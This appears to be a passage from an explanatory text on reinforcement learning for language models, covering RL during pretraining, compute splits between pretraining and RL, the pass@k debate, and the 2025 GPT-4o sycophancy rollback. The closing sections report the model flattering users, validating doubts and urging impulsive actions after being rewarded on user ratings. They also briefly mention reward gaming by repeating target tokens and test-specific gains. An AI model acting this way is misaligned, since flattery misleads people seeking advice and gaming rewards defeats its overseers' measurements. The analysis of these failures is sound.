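Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, describe the version they developed at Nvidia. The training program stops at one randomly chosen token in a document, and the model writes a thought about what comes next without seeing it. The same model then gives a probability to the real next token, with both the document so far and the thought in view. The reward for the thought $z$ is

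$$r(z)=\log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t},z)-\log \pi_\phi(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the real next token and $x_{<t}$ is the text before it. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_\phi$ is a copy of it that predicts the next token without first generating a thought. After each training step, the copy's weights move a thousandth of the way towards the current model's. If the copy were frozen, the model would too easily outperform it, and if the copy always matched the current model, the reward would shrink towards zero.

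Suppose a document reads "17 × 24 =" and continues with 408, to which the copy gives a probability of 0.05. If the model's thought correctly multiplies the numbers and raises the probability to 0.9, the reward is $\log(0.9/0.05)=\log 18$, or about 2.89. If the thought gets the calculation wrong and lowers the probability to 0.01, the reward is $\log 0.2$, or about −1.61. The model writes 16 thoughts for the same position, and training makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. RLP doesn't include the ordinary next-token loss, and it applies its updates only to the thought tokens.

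Most text offers less to work out. One of the paper's samples is a news story about a school ornament competition, cut off after "The four winning classes will". The model generates a thought that the article "is outlining contest logistics" and that a detail such as what the classes receive is likely to come next. The thought is sensible, but it is about how news stories usually go. If it raised the probability of the real next word from 0.25 to 0.30, the reward would be only 0.18.

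### Right or wrong

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) had already proposed Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), which uses a coarser reward. The model thinks, then makes a prediction, and gets 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the real continuation and 0 otherwise. The researchers distrusted rewards for helpful thoughts because, in an earlier method, the model could earn them by repeating the target token in its thought.

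RLP rewards a thought for naming a token, on average, only if the model has good reason to expect that token. Suppose two next words are equally likely and the copy gives each a probability of 0.5. If a thought picks one at random, raising it to 0.9 and lowering the other to 0.1, its average reward is $\tfrac12\log(0.9/0.5)+\tfrac12\log(0.1/0.5)$, or about −0.51. RPT's right-or-wrong reward averages 0.5 whichever word the model picks. If one word is right 60 percent of the time, the model maximizes its average RPT reward by always predicting that word, so it has no incentive to express doubt.

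Dong and colleagues took a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, using a smaller model to pick out tokens that were hard to predict. On the hardest test tokens, the trained model predicted 23.75 percent correctly after thinking, compared with 20.43 percent for the starting model without thinking. The gain is small for reasoning that can run to thousands of tokens, but the training also improved results on other tasks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, accuracy with reasoning rose from 68.9 to 71.1 percent.

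After further RL on problems with known answers, the RPT model scored 58.3 percent on 200 test questions, and the starting model given the same RL scored 52.7. A third model, which had continued next-token training on the same mathematics text, scored 13.0. It had fallen to 10.7 percent before the RL, probably because training on plain solutions taught a reasoning model to stop reasoning. So this control is weak evidence of what next-token training could do for a model that doesn't yet reason at length.

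In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data*, Li, Li and colleagues at Tencent (2025) rewarded a model for predicting whole sentences rather than tokens. The model thinks, then writes either the next sentence or a missing sentence, using the text on both sides. A judge model gives a reward of 1 if the prediction means the same as the beginning of the real text, and 0 otherwise. At first the prediction had to match exactly one real sentence, but the model often wrote several sentences' worth and received no reward. Accepting a match with a beginning of any length made training more stable and improved the results.

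The Tencent method raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 20.6 to 27.2 percent on AIME 2024. After RL with checkable rewards, the model reached 29.9 percent with the method and 27.6 without it, so the lead fell from 6.6 points to 2.3. The model had first been fine-tuned on instructions, and its training text included selected mathematics questions and answers as well as web pages. Li and colleagues don't report a control that spent the same compute on next-token prediction.

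Rewarding a model for matching the meaning of a sentence may not train it better than rewarding exact token matches, though it seems fairer. *Is Next-Chunk Reasoning RL Really Better than SFT?* (2026) compared the two rewards from the same starting model. The token-matching reward improved scores faster, and after 250 steps the model trained with it scored slightly higher on all three tests.

If the model skips the thought, RL on text becomes very close to next-token prediction. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the ordinary loss produces the same average update as an RL task in which the model samples one token and gets a reward of $1/\pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ if the token is correct and 0 otherwise. The reward for a correct token is therefore 100 if its probability is 0.01 and 2 if its probability is 0.5. The larger reward makes up for how rarely the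 model would sample an unlikely token. A flat reward of 1 lacks this correction, so without thoughts it would teach the model little about correct tokens to which it assigns low probability.

Wu and colleagues adjusted this built-in reward throughout pretraining on 500 billion tokens and midtraining on another 100 billion. Somewhat larger rewards for correct tokens make a model more confident. In models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, they led to better mathematics scores after RL than smaller rewards did. The adjustment should add little compute, because the model generates no thoughts, but it also gives the model no practice at reasoning.

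### A lead that halves

Hatamizadeh and colleagues applied RLP to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using a billion tokens of general pretraining text. As a control, they continued next-token training on the same text. They then post-trained all the models identically, first fine-tuning them on reasoning traces and then running RL on mathematics problems. The overall averages cover mathematics and science tests.

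| | Base model | Continued next-token training | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, before post-training | 30.32 | 30.85 | 36.03 |
| Overall, after post-training | 39.34 | 39.90 | 42.51 |
| MMLU, before | 50.08 | 41.95 | 56.14 |
| MMLU, after | 58.36 | 59.00 | 61.50 |
| GSM8K, before | 54.16 | 72.85 | 74.48 |
| GSM8K, after | 78.22 | 78.70 | 80.50 |

The paper says that the gains compound with post-training. RLP does stay ahead, but its lead over continued training falls from about 5.2 points to 2.6. (The mathematics averages behind these figures divide the sum of five scores by six. Dividing by five raises the overall averages by about 2 points and leaves leads of 5.2 and 2.7.)

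Much of RLP's lead before post-training comes from science questions, and part of that science lead comes from damage to the control. Continued training on ordinary text lowered the control's MMLU score by 8 points, and post-training then raised it above its original level. A billion tokens of ordinary text is unlikely to erase that much knowledge, so the control had probably become worse at giving a usable answer. On GSM8K, where continued training caused no such drop, RLP's lead was under 2 points both before and after post-training.

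The control also used far less compute, because RLP generates 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens for every document. Hatamizadeh and colleagues addressed this in a separate experiment with Nemotron-CrossThink, a collection of questions and answers with reasoning. RLP on 170 million tokens averaged 43.36. Next-token training averaged 35.01 on the same number of tokens and 38.04 on 6 billion, which the researchers estimate took as much compute as RLP.

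That estimate looks about right. RLP ran for 200 steps with 512 documents each, so it generated at most 3.4 billion tokens of thoughts. At the 10 operations per parameter per generated token given earlier for RL, that takes as much compute as ordinary training on about 5.6 billion tokens. So thinking before predicting seems to use compute better than training on more text, at least on this dataset. But the researchers didn't post-train the compute-matched control, so the lead of 5.3 points may shrink after post-training, as the other lead did.

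RLP also worked on documents that contain no exercises. When trained on academic papers, the model averaged 41.71, not far below its result with question-and-answer data. This is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on data resembling the tests, although the equal-compute comparison covers only the question-and-answer data.

The results depended heavily on how long the thoughts could be. With a limit of 64 tokens, the model averaged 11.50, far below the untrained model's 34.03. The average rose to 24.65 with a limit of 512 and to 42.17 with a limit of 2,048. Training with short thoughts probably taught the model to stop before it had finished working. Some of RLP's benefit may come from learning to write at the length that test problems need.

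### Twelve billion parameters

For a larger test, the researchers took Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 after 19.8 trillion tokens of pretraining and trained it with RLP on 250 million tokens. They compared it with the same model after the full 20 trillion, so the baseline had another 200 billion tokens of ordinary training, which took far more compute than RLP.

RLP raised the overall average from 42.81 to 61.32. After identical post-training, the baseline averaged 65.31 and RLP 68.09, so RLP's lead shrank from 18.5 points to 2.8. Most of the initial gain probably came from the model learning to answer in a usable way. Before post-training, the baseline scored 25.25 percent on GPQA, about the same as guessing. Post-training alone raised its MMLU score from 54.12 to 73.55.

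RLP lowered the model's score on AMC23, a set of contest problems, from 70.63 to 57.19 percent, and on MATH-500 from 79.95 to 78.68 percent. After post-training, RLP was ahead on both, and AMC23 accounted for about two thirds of its lead in mathematics. On science questions, the result depended on how the model chose its tokens. RLP led by 5.6 points on average when the model always took the most probable token, but the baseline led by 2.0 when it sampled, scoring 73.21 percent on MMLU-Pro compared with 66.96 for RLP. A small advantage for RLP is plausible here, but results varied a lot between tests, which the average doesn't show.

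RLP also needs a model that can already write relevant thoughts, because a network with random weights would produce nothing useful to reinforce. The earliest checkpoint the researchers started from was the 12-billion-parameter model after 4 trillion tokens of training. RLP raised its GSM8K score from 29.56 to 81.42 percent, but its MMLU score only rose from 11.59 to 13.10 percent, well below chance. The researchers didn't compare these gains with those from more next-token training. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) prepares the model in a separate step. It first trains the model by next-token prediction to imitate thoughts that a teacher added to pretraining text, then uses RL to find out which thoughts help. Both methods add to ordinary pretraining rather than replacing it.

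### Matching the features of real text

RLP rewards the model's thoughts but never has it continue a document from its own words. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) introduced energy-based fine-tuning (EBFT), in which the model writes continuations but no thoughts. The model reads the opening of a real text and writes several continuations of eight tokens each. A frozen copy of the original model then reads each continuation, and the training program records some of the copy's internal activations as a list of numbers, called the continuation's features. EBFT trains the model to make the average features of its continuations match those of the real text.

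With $n$ continuations, where $\phi_j$ is the features of continuation $j$ and $\phi_{\text{real}}$ those of the real text, the reward in its basic form is

$$r_j=2\,\phi_j\cdot\phi_{\text{real}}-\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi_j\cdot\phi_k$$

The product of two lists is large when their features are similar, so the first term rewards a continuation for resembling the real one, and the second penalises it for resembling the model's other attempts.

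Suppose that after a certain opening, real texts continue with A 60 percent of the time and with B 40 percent. Let the product be 1 for two identical continuations and 0 for A with B. If the model always writes A, the average reward for A is $2\times0.6-2=-0.8$, while an occasional B would get $2\times0.4=0.8$. Training makes B more common until the model writes A 60 percent of the time, when both average rewards are zero. A right-or-wrong reward would train the model to always write A.

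Jelassi and colleagues compared EBFT with supervised fine-tuning and with RL that rewards code for passing tests. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 100,000 programming questions with solutions. Pass@16 is the share of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled programs was correct. The last two columns show how far the model is from real solutions, so lower is better.

| Method | Most probable program correct | One sampled program correct | Pass@16 | Next-token loss | Feature loss |
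|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 48.4% | 42.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 48.3% | 45.5% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| RL | 53.5% | 51.0% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then RL | 52.4% | 52.9% | 74.9% | 0.389 | 0.402 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 51.0% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

EBFT did about as well as RL without running any tests, though RL after supervised fine-tuning was still the best when the model had to succeed with one sampled program. The methods differed more in calibration, which here means how well the model's probabilities fit real text. RL raised the next-token loss by 0.436, so the model gave the real tokens about 35 percent less probability on average than it had before training. EBFT lowered the loss more than supervised fine-tuning did, even though supervised fine-tuning trains on that loss directly.

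Jelassi and colleagues explain that surprising last result by showing mathematically that a rescaled version of their features approximates the next-token loss for whole sequences. Extra compute may also have helped EBFT. Each method made two passes over the data, but EBFT also generated and scored continuations, which makes each update slower. The table lists each method's best results across several settings, so the smaller gaps may not mean much.

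When trained on raw Python code without questions or tests, which this kind of RL can't use, models solved 54.8 percent of problems with EBFT and 50.4 percent with supervised fine-tuning. In translation, EBFT beat RL on COMET, a learned measure of quality, but RL after supervised fine-tuning scored higher on BLEU, the measure it was trained to maximise.

It is less clear that EBFT works by comparing meanings. Features from a network with random weights did only modestly worse, and features from a larger model did no better. Much of the benefit may come from having the model write its own text and comparing that with a real continuation. The researchers tested EBFT on models with up to 7 billion parameters and recommend it as a stage after ordinary training.

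### What the document still decides

The methods address different parts of the mismatch between pretraining and use.

| Method | What the model writes in training | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| RLP | A thought | A higher probability for the real next token |
| RPT | A thought and a short prediction | An exact match with the document |
| Tencent's method | A thought and a sentence | The same meaning as the document |
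| EBFT | A continuation of eight tokens | Features like those of the document |

RLP, RPT and Tencent's method give the model practice at thinking before it predicts, which ordinary pretraining doesn't. But every prediction still starts from a real document, so the model doesn't learn to continue its own earlier answers. EBFT addresses this weakness of teacher forcing over short stretches, because each token after the first follows the model's own output.

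All four methods still measure success against the document. Jelassi and colleagues criticise the three thinking methods for basing their rewards on predicting the pretraining text, but the same criticism applies to their own method, EBFT. In the invented forum, a right-or-wrong reward for predicting the kind of post would favour always predicting idle chat, and EBFT would train the model to match the forum's own mix of posts. RLP would reward any thought that improved prediction of the next post, including a correct prediction that nobody would help. A developer who wants right answers still has to choose documents that contain them or reward the model for being right.

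## Dividing compute between text prediction and reinforcement learning on tasks

RL with checkable rewards, which many papers abbreviate as RLVR, usually gives 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for anything else. GRPO, which scores several attempts at a problem against their average, gives attempt $i$, with reward $r_i$, the weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

If 2 of 8 attempts at a problem succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Training then makes each correct attempt more likely, with a weight of 1.73, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of −0.58. If all 8 fail, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes, which normally requires pretraining. A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between pretraining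 and reinforcement learning.

### Chess as a test case

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in chess, where they could control everything a model saw before RL. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games from the website Lichess, written as lists of moves. Before pretraining, they removed every game that included a position used in later training or testing.

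Supervised fine-tuning then taught the models to reason in a fixed format. The training text for each puzzle listed several lines of play that a 200-million-parameter model had tried, and ended with the one that a chess engine rated best. Finally, the researchers ran RL on 62,300 puzzles, with a reward of 1 for the correct solution and 0 otherwise. They did 36 runs, starting from models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters that had trained on different numbers of tokens.

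They summarised the results on 554 test puzzles of medium to high difficulty in one formula:

$$R(C_{\text{RL}},N,T)=f\big(L(N,T)\big)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C_{\text{RL}}-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

$R$ is the share of puzzles the model solves in one attempt (pass@1). $N$ is the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the number of operations spent on RL. $L$ is the next-token loss on held-out games after pretraining. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference amount of RL compute, $10^{20}$ operations. The function $f$ gives the predicted score at that amount, and $g$ gives the predicted gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. If $g$ were 0.05, reducing RL compute from $C_{\text{ref}}$ to a tenth of it would lower the predicted score by 5 percentage points.

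The fitted parts are

$$L(N,T)=0.412+\frac{A}{N^{0.401}}+\frac{B}{T^{0.679}},\qquad f(L)=0.031+129.85\,e^{-12.85L},\qquad g(N,T)=a+b\log_{10}T+c\log_{10}N$$

where $A$, $B$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. Lower pretraining loss predicts a higher score after the same amount of RL. A fall in loss from 0.50 to 0.48 raises $f$ from 24 to 30 percent. The link was already strong at $10^{16}$ operations of RL (a rank correlation of 0.93) and nearly perfect at $10^{20}$ (0.99). According to the formula, the loss can't fall below 0.412 however long pretraining runs, so $f$ can't rise above about 68 percent.

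More pretraining data also increases the gain from later RL compute. Refitting the formula four times, leaving out one model size each time, gave values of $b$ between 0.016 and 0.019. Pretraining on ten times as many tokens therefore adds a little under 2 points to the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. Model size had a smaller effect, with $c$ between 0.004 and 0.014.

The formula puts no ceiling on the gains from RL compute, so it must fail eventually. Only the 20-million-parameter models were trained long enough for their scores to start levelling off. Their estimated ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 percent and were higher for the models with lower pretraining loss. So in these runs, more RL couldn't fully make up for weak pretraining.

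### One budget, divided

Shen and colleagues used the formula to search for the best split at total budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ operations. The best share for RL rose with the budget, from about 20 percent when the best model size was 50 million parameters to about 28 percent when it was 680 million.

Take the larger model and, for illustration, a budget of $10^{20}$ operations. RL gets $2.8\times10^{19}$ and pretraining $7.2\times10^{19}$, ignoring supervised fine-tuning, which would take about 1 percent. Pretraining takes $6N$ operations per token and RL takes $10N$, so the budget pays for

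$$T=\frac{7.2\times10^{19}}{6\times 6.8\times10^{8}}\approx 17.6\text{ billion tokens of games}$$

and

$$\frac{2.8\times10^{19}}{10\times 6.8\times10^{8}}\approx 4.1\text{ billion tokens of RL}$$

counting both the puzzles and the model's attempts at them. At the best split, an extra operation raises the predicted score by the same amount in either phase, since otherwise it would pay to move some compute across. Pretraining is 2.6 times as large as RL here, so a 1 percent increase in pretraining must be worth about 2.6 times as much as a 1 percent increase in RL. The predicted score changes little near the best split, so a developer who missed it by a few points would lose almost nothing.

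The fit covers models with 20 to 680 million parameters and $10^{16}$ to $10^{20}$ operations of RL. Its predictions get worse outside that range. When the researchers fitted the formula without the 680-million-parameter runs and then predicted them, the typical error was 4.8 points, compared with 1.3 to 1.7 points for the smaller sizes. Large commercial models are far outside the range, so the 28 percent figure is weak evidence about them.

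Chess also differs from language in ways that affect the split. The exponent on $T$ is 0.68 for chess and about 0.28 for ordinary text, so additional tokens reduce the loss much faster in chess. The chess score also counts only puzzles like those used in RL, whereas a general assistant needs pretraining to handle requests that resemble no RL problem, which is a reason to give RL a smaller share. RL should also get a smaller share if users can check several answers and keep the best, because the chance of at least one success in many attempts depended more on pretraining than pass@1 did.

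The researchers repeated part of the study with a 1-billion-parameter language model. They ran RL on mathematics problems from 14 checkpoints, saved after the model had trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Again, lower loss predicted higher scores after RL, and more tokens predicted faster gains. Because this test used only one model size, it supports these two relationships but not the 28 percent figure.

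### What released models spent

The available figures for released models are lower. InstructGPT's RL used 1.6 percent as many operations as GPT-3's pretraining. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons at length, all of post-training, including the supervised stages, took about 8 percent of the final GPU-hours.

Post-training's share of compute also depends on whether a developer counts experiments and failed runs. For Olmo 3, these made up a larger fraction of post-training compute than of pretraining compute. If the ratios for the whole model family also hold for the reasoning version, counting these runs raises post-training's share from 8 percent to at least 23 percent.

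RL's share of compute can also differ greatly depending on whether it is measured in GPU-hours or operations. During RL, models generate text one token at a time, which leaves much of a processor idle. Shen and colleagues report that 2,000 steps of RL on a 50-million-parameter model took about 160 GPU-hours. With their batch sizes, that is at most about $8\times10^{18}$ operations, and the same chips could in principle have done roughly 70 times as many in that time. Very small models use chips inefficiently in any phase of training, so the gap should be narrower for large ones. Still, if RL used 28 percent of a developer's operations, it would probably account for a much larger share of the cost.

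### RL after four billion tokens

Developers normally finish pretraining before they start RL. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, tested how much pretraining RL needs. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way, and trained each checkpoint with RL, supervised fine-tuning, or both in sequence. They changed neither the next-token objective nor the RL objective, unlike RLP, which rewards thoughts about ordinary documents.

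RL raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2 percent to about 18 percent after 4 billion tokens of pretraining, a fifth of what a common rule recommends for a model of this size. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did about as well as supervised fine-tuning followed by RL, without using any worked solutions in post-training. With fewer than 10 billion tokens, RL alone failed to improve the model at all on some random seeds, and the reported scores leave those runs out.

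The pretraining text was also unusually suitable, since a fifth of it was mathematics and it included FLAN's instructions. On the harder problems in MATH, RL from these checkpoints did less well relative to supervised fine-tuning. To remedy this, the researchers pretrained a model four times as large and, separately, added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the original model's pretraining. The larger model started from a higher score but gained no more from RL, whereas the extra data substantially increased the gain from RL. This fits the chess result, in which RL's rate of improvement depended more on data than on model size.

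Bansal and colleagues trained every version until it stopped improving, so they show that RL can work early in pretraining, but not that it is a good use of compute then. In chess, RL from weakly pretrained checkpoints brought limited gains.

They also combined the two kinds of training. At each step, they computed one update from a batch of RL attempts and another from a batch of worked solutions, both starting from the same weights, and applied the average. They kept separate running statistics for each update so that neither distorted the other's step size. Among methods that used one worked solution per problem, averaging had the highest pass@32 at every checkpoint. Its pass@1 was lower than that of either RL or supervised fine-tuning alone. A developer would therefore choose averaging when a later step can pick out the right answer from several attempts, but not when the model's only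 attempt goes straight to the user.

Worked solutions seem to show the model approaches it would rarely try by itself. Supervised fine-tuning on all of the roughly 23 solutions available for each problem beat RL on pass@32, though few subjects have that many solutions per problem. Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points on average, while RL left them almost unchanged. Averaging also avoided this drop.

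### When worked examples are rare

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) explains how RL can succeed quickly where prediction alone seems to have failed. The paper's model reads a list of numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to give their product. In a fraction $p$ of the training texts, the answer comes at the end of a chain of running products. The rest give only the answer. The long texts are easy to learn, because each running product takes one multiplication. Learning to give the product of 50 numbers in a single step is extremely hard, so on the short texts the model can only guess.

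Next-token prediction teaches the model to produce each kind of answer as often as it occurs in the training data. The model writes a long, correct answer with probability $p$ and a short guess otherwise, and half of the guesses are right. But if it always picks the most probable token, it may never write a long answer. Every long answer begins with the first number in the list, while a short guess is equally likely to be either value, so the first number is the most probable start. After that, the answer continues with probability $2p/(1+p)$ and ends with probability $(1-p)/(1+p)$. If $p$ is below one third, ending is more likely, so the model repeats the first number and stops, which is right half the time.

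RL changes the proportions, because long answers are always correct and short ones only half the time. In the simplest version, the model trains only on its own correct answers, and the share of long ones becomes

$$p'=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)/2}=\frac{2p}{1+p}$$

This doubles the odds of a long answer in each round. If 5 percent of the texts are long, the odds start at 1 to 19 and reach 16 to 19 after four rounds. By then, 46 percent of answers are long, well above one third, and the model answers correctly every time.

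A transformer trained on lists of 50 numbers, with $p$ at 0.25, still had chance-level accuracy after about 10 million texts. RL then raised its accuracy to 100 percent using a tiny fraction of that number. Tsilivis and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K with the reasoning removed from 95 percent of the solutions. Its accuracy levelled off below that of a model trained with all the reasoning, and RL quickly closed the gap.

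The explanation assumes that the pretraining data contains correct worked examples and that the model has learned from them. In the hardest multiplication test, with seven-digit numbers and 10 percent long examples, the model never learned the long method and RL couldn't help. RL also failed on the invented arithmetic problems of Zhang, Neubig and Yue when pretraining contained too few examples.

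### Whether RL adds abilities

In the multiplication experiments, RL raised accuracy from almost 0 to 100 percent when the system always picked the most probable token. But if a pretrained model writes out the long method and gets the right answer in 10 percent of its samples, at least one of 32 samples will be correct about 97 percent of the time ($1-0.9^{32}$). By that measure, the model could already multiply before RL, and RL added almost nothing.

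Researchers have argued since 2025 over how to measure what RL adds to a model. Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, for large k. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they found that RL raises pass@1, but the base model overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts. They concluded that RL reweights abilities the base model already has, a view close to the superficial alignment hypothesis.

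| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

RL has nearly tripled the number of correct first answers, but the model no longer solves problem B. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) explains why ordinary RL struggles to reverse such losses. On problems at the edge of a model's ability, every attempt fails, so RL has no success to reinforce.

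Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, reply that the falling totals hide real gains. A model that solves a problem once in 8 attempts has around a 1 in 8 chance of success, so its pass@256 on that problem is already almost exactly 1. Further training on the problem can't raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of answers the model gives. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH for 20 passes. Problems it solved in at least 7 of 8 attempts grew from 16 to 64 percent of the training weight. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

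After RL, the model solved some problems that it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost a larger number that it could solve before. Some of the gains may be luck, because a model has about a 60 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts at a problem it solves 0.2 percent of the time. Stronger evidence comes from another experiment by the same team, in which training only on problems with no successes in 8 attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their setup penalises wrong answers, so the model can learn which attempts to avoid even from a problem with no successes.

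*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* cites another reply, from Liu and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. Training length can't be the whole explanation, since longer training made pass@256 worse in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. The choice of problems and the details of the method probably matter more.

Bansal and colleagues found that the effect of RL also depends on the training before it. RL applied directly to their pretrained checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. After supervised fine-tuning on the same questions, RL raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the model had already seen the solutions during fine-tuning, so it had little left to discover through RL. But 32 attempts are far fewer than 256, and an early checkpoint has more room to improve than a finished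 base model.

The chess experiments give a closer view, because Shen and colleagues could calculate the probability of every legal move. If RL only sharpened the earlier model, it would raise each move's probability to some power $\alpha$ above 1 and rescale:

$$\pi_{\text{RL}}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{SFT}}(a\mid s)^{\alpha}$$

Here $a$ is a move, $s$ is a position, and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ and $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ are the models before and after RL. The best single value of $\alpha$ after 750 steps was 1.35, so there was some sharpening, but it accounted for only 17 percent of the change. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5 percent probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move.

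Raising a move's probability from below 5 percent does not necessarily count as adding a new ability by the pass@k standard. A move with a probability of 4 percent has a 73 percent chance of appearing at least once in 32 samples. RL can also make wrong moves more likely, which helps explain why it can improve the first answer without improving the best of many.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (November 2026) supports the sharpening view with evidence from inside the models. It concludes that RL changes the final distribution of outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. The finding covers only one kind of representation, and it doesn't rule out that RL teaches a model to combine familiar steps in new ways.

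A user who reads only one answer benefits from higher pass@1, whether or not training gave the model a new ability. Rare correct answers matter more when software can generate many attempts and test them, as a coding agent does. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that losing these rare answers makes a model less useful for such work even when pass@1 improves. It tests a method for preserving the ability to solve problems that the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from keeping those problems solvable, though the evidence covers only one model family and two mathematics benchmarks.

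## Two cases where the closest match did worse: user ratings and test-like dilemmas

No program or answer key can check personal advice or a difficult ethical choice, so a developer has to reward or demonstrate some stand-in for good behaviour. Even if the prompts $c$ in the RL objective $J(\theta)$ come from exactly the right distribution $\rho$, the score $R(c,o)$ can be higher for the wrong replies. OpenAI had this problem in 2025 when it rewarded ChatGPT for pleasing its actual users. Anthropic had a related problem when it trained its Claude models on dilemmas built like those in one of its own tests. The models did better on that test but not on broader checks of their conduct.

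### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the next year. For each update, the developers test many small changes separately, then combine them in one model. During RL, they score replies with several reward signals, for example for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update of 25 April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

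In principle, this matched deployment more closely than InstructGPT's training, because users rated their own conversations, while InstructGPT's hired labellers had to guess what a customer wanted. But the updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

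The company's explanation is that users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and that the update as a whole weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of a user. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Changes that pass separately can fail together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9.

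| Weight of primary signal | Weight of user ratings | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The honest reply still scores higher with either change alone, but flattery scores slightly higher with both, so RL will make flattery more common for as long as training continues.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It has not described an experiment that repeats the update without the user ratings, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

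### Why the checks missed it

Before the release, the new model did well in most offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts. OpenAI then gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use, and they seemed to like it. Some staff who tested the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. No test required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B test results than to the testers' impressions, a decision it now describes as "the wrong call".

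The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use, so it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the new reward had trained the model to earn. If people rate flattery highly, a more flattering model will earn more reward in training and also do better in the test. The developers needed a measure that didn't depend on how pleased the user was at that moment.

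The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published while it was still working on fixes, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also decided to test for sycophancy before each release, and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the A/B results are good.

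OpenAI also noticed that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Flattery does more damage when someone wants personal advice than when they want a table reformatted, and the person asking for advice is poorly placed to notice it.

### A second objective mismatch

Chaudhari and colleagues used "objective mismatch" for the gap between next-token prediction and a user's goals. In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra (2023) apply the term to a gap within RLHF, between the reward model's score and how useful the trained model is. They borrow it from a branch of RL in which a system first learns to predict how its surroundings will respond, then uses those predictions to choose actions. More accurate predictions don't always lead to better actions, because the remaining errors may fall in the situations that matter.

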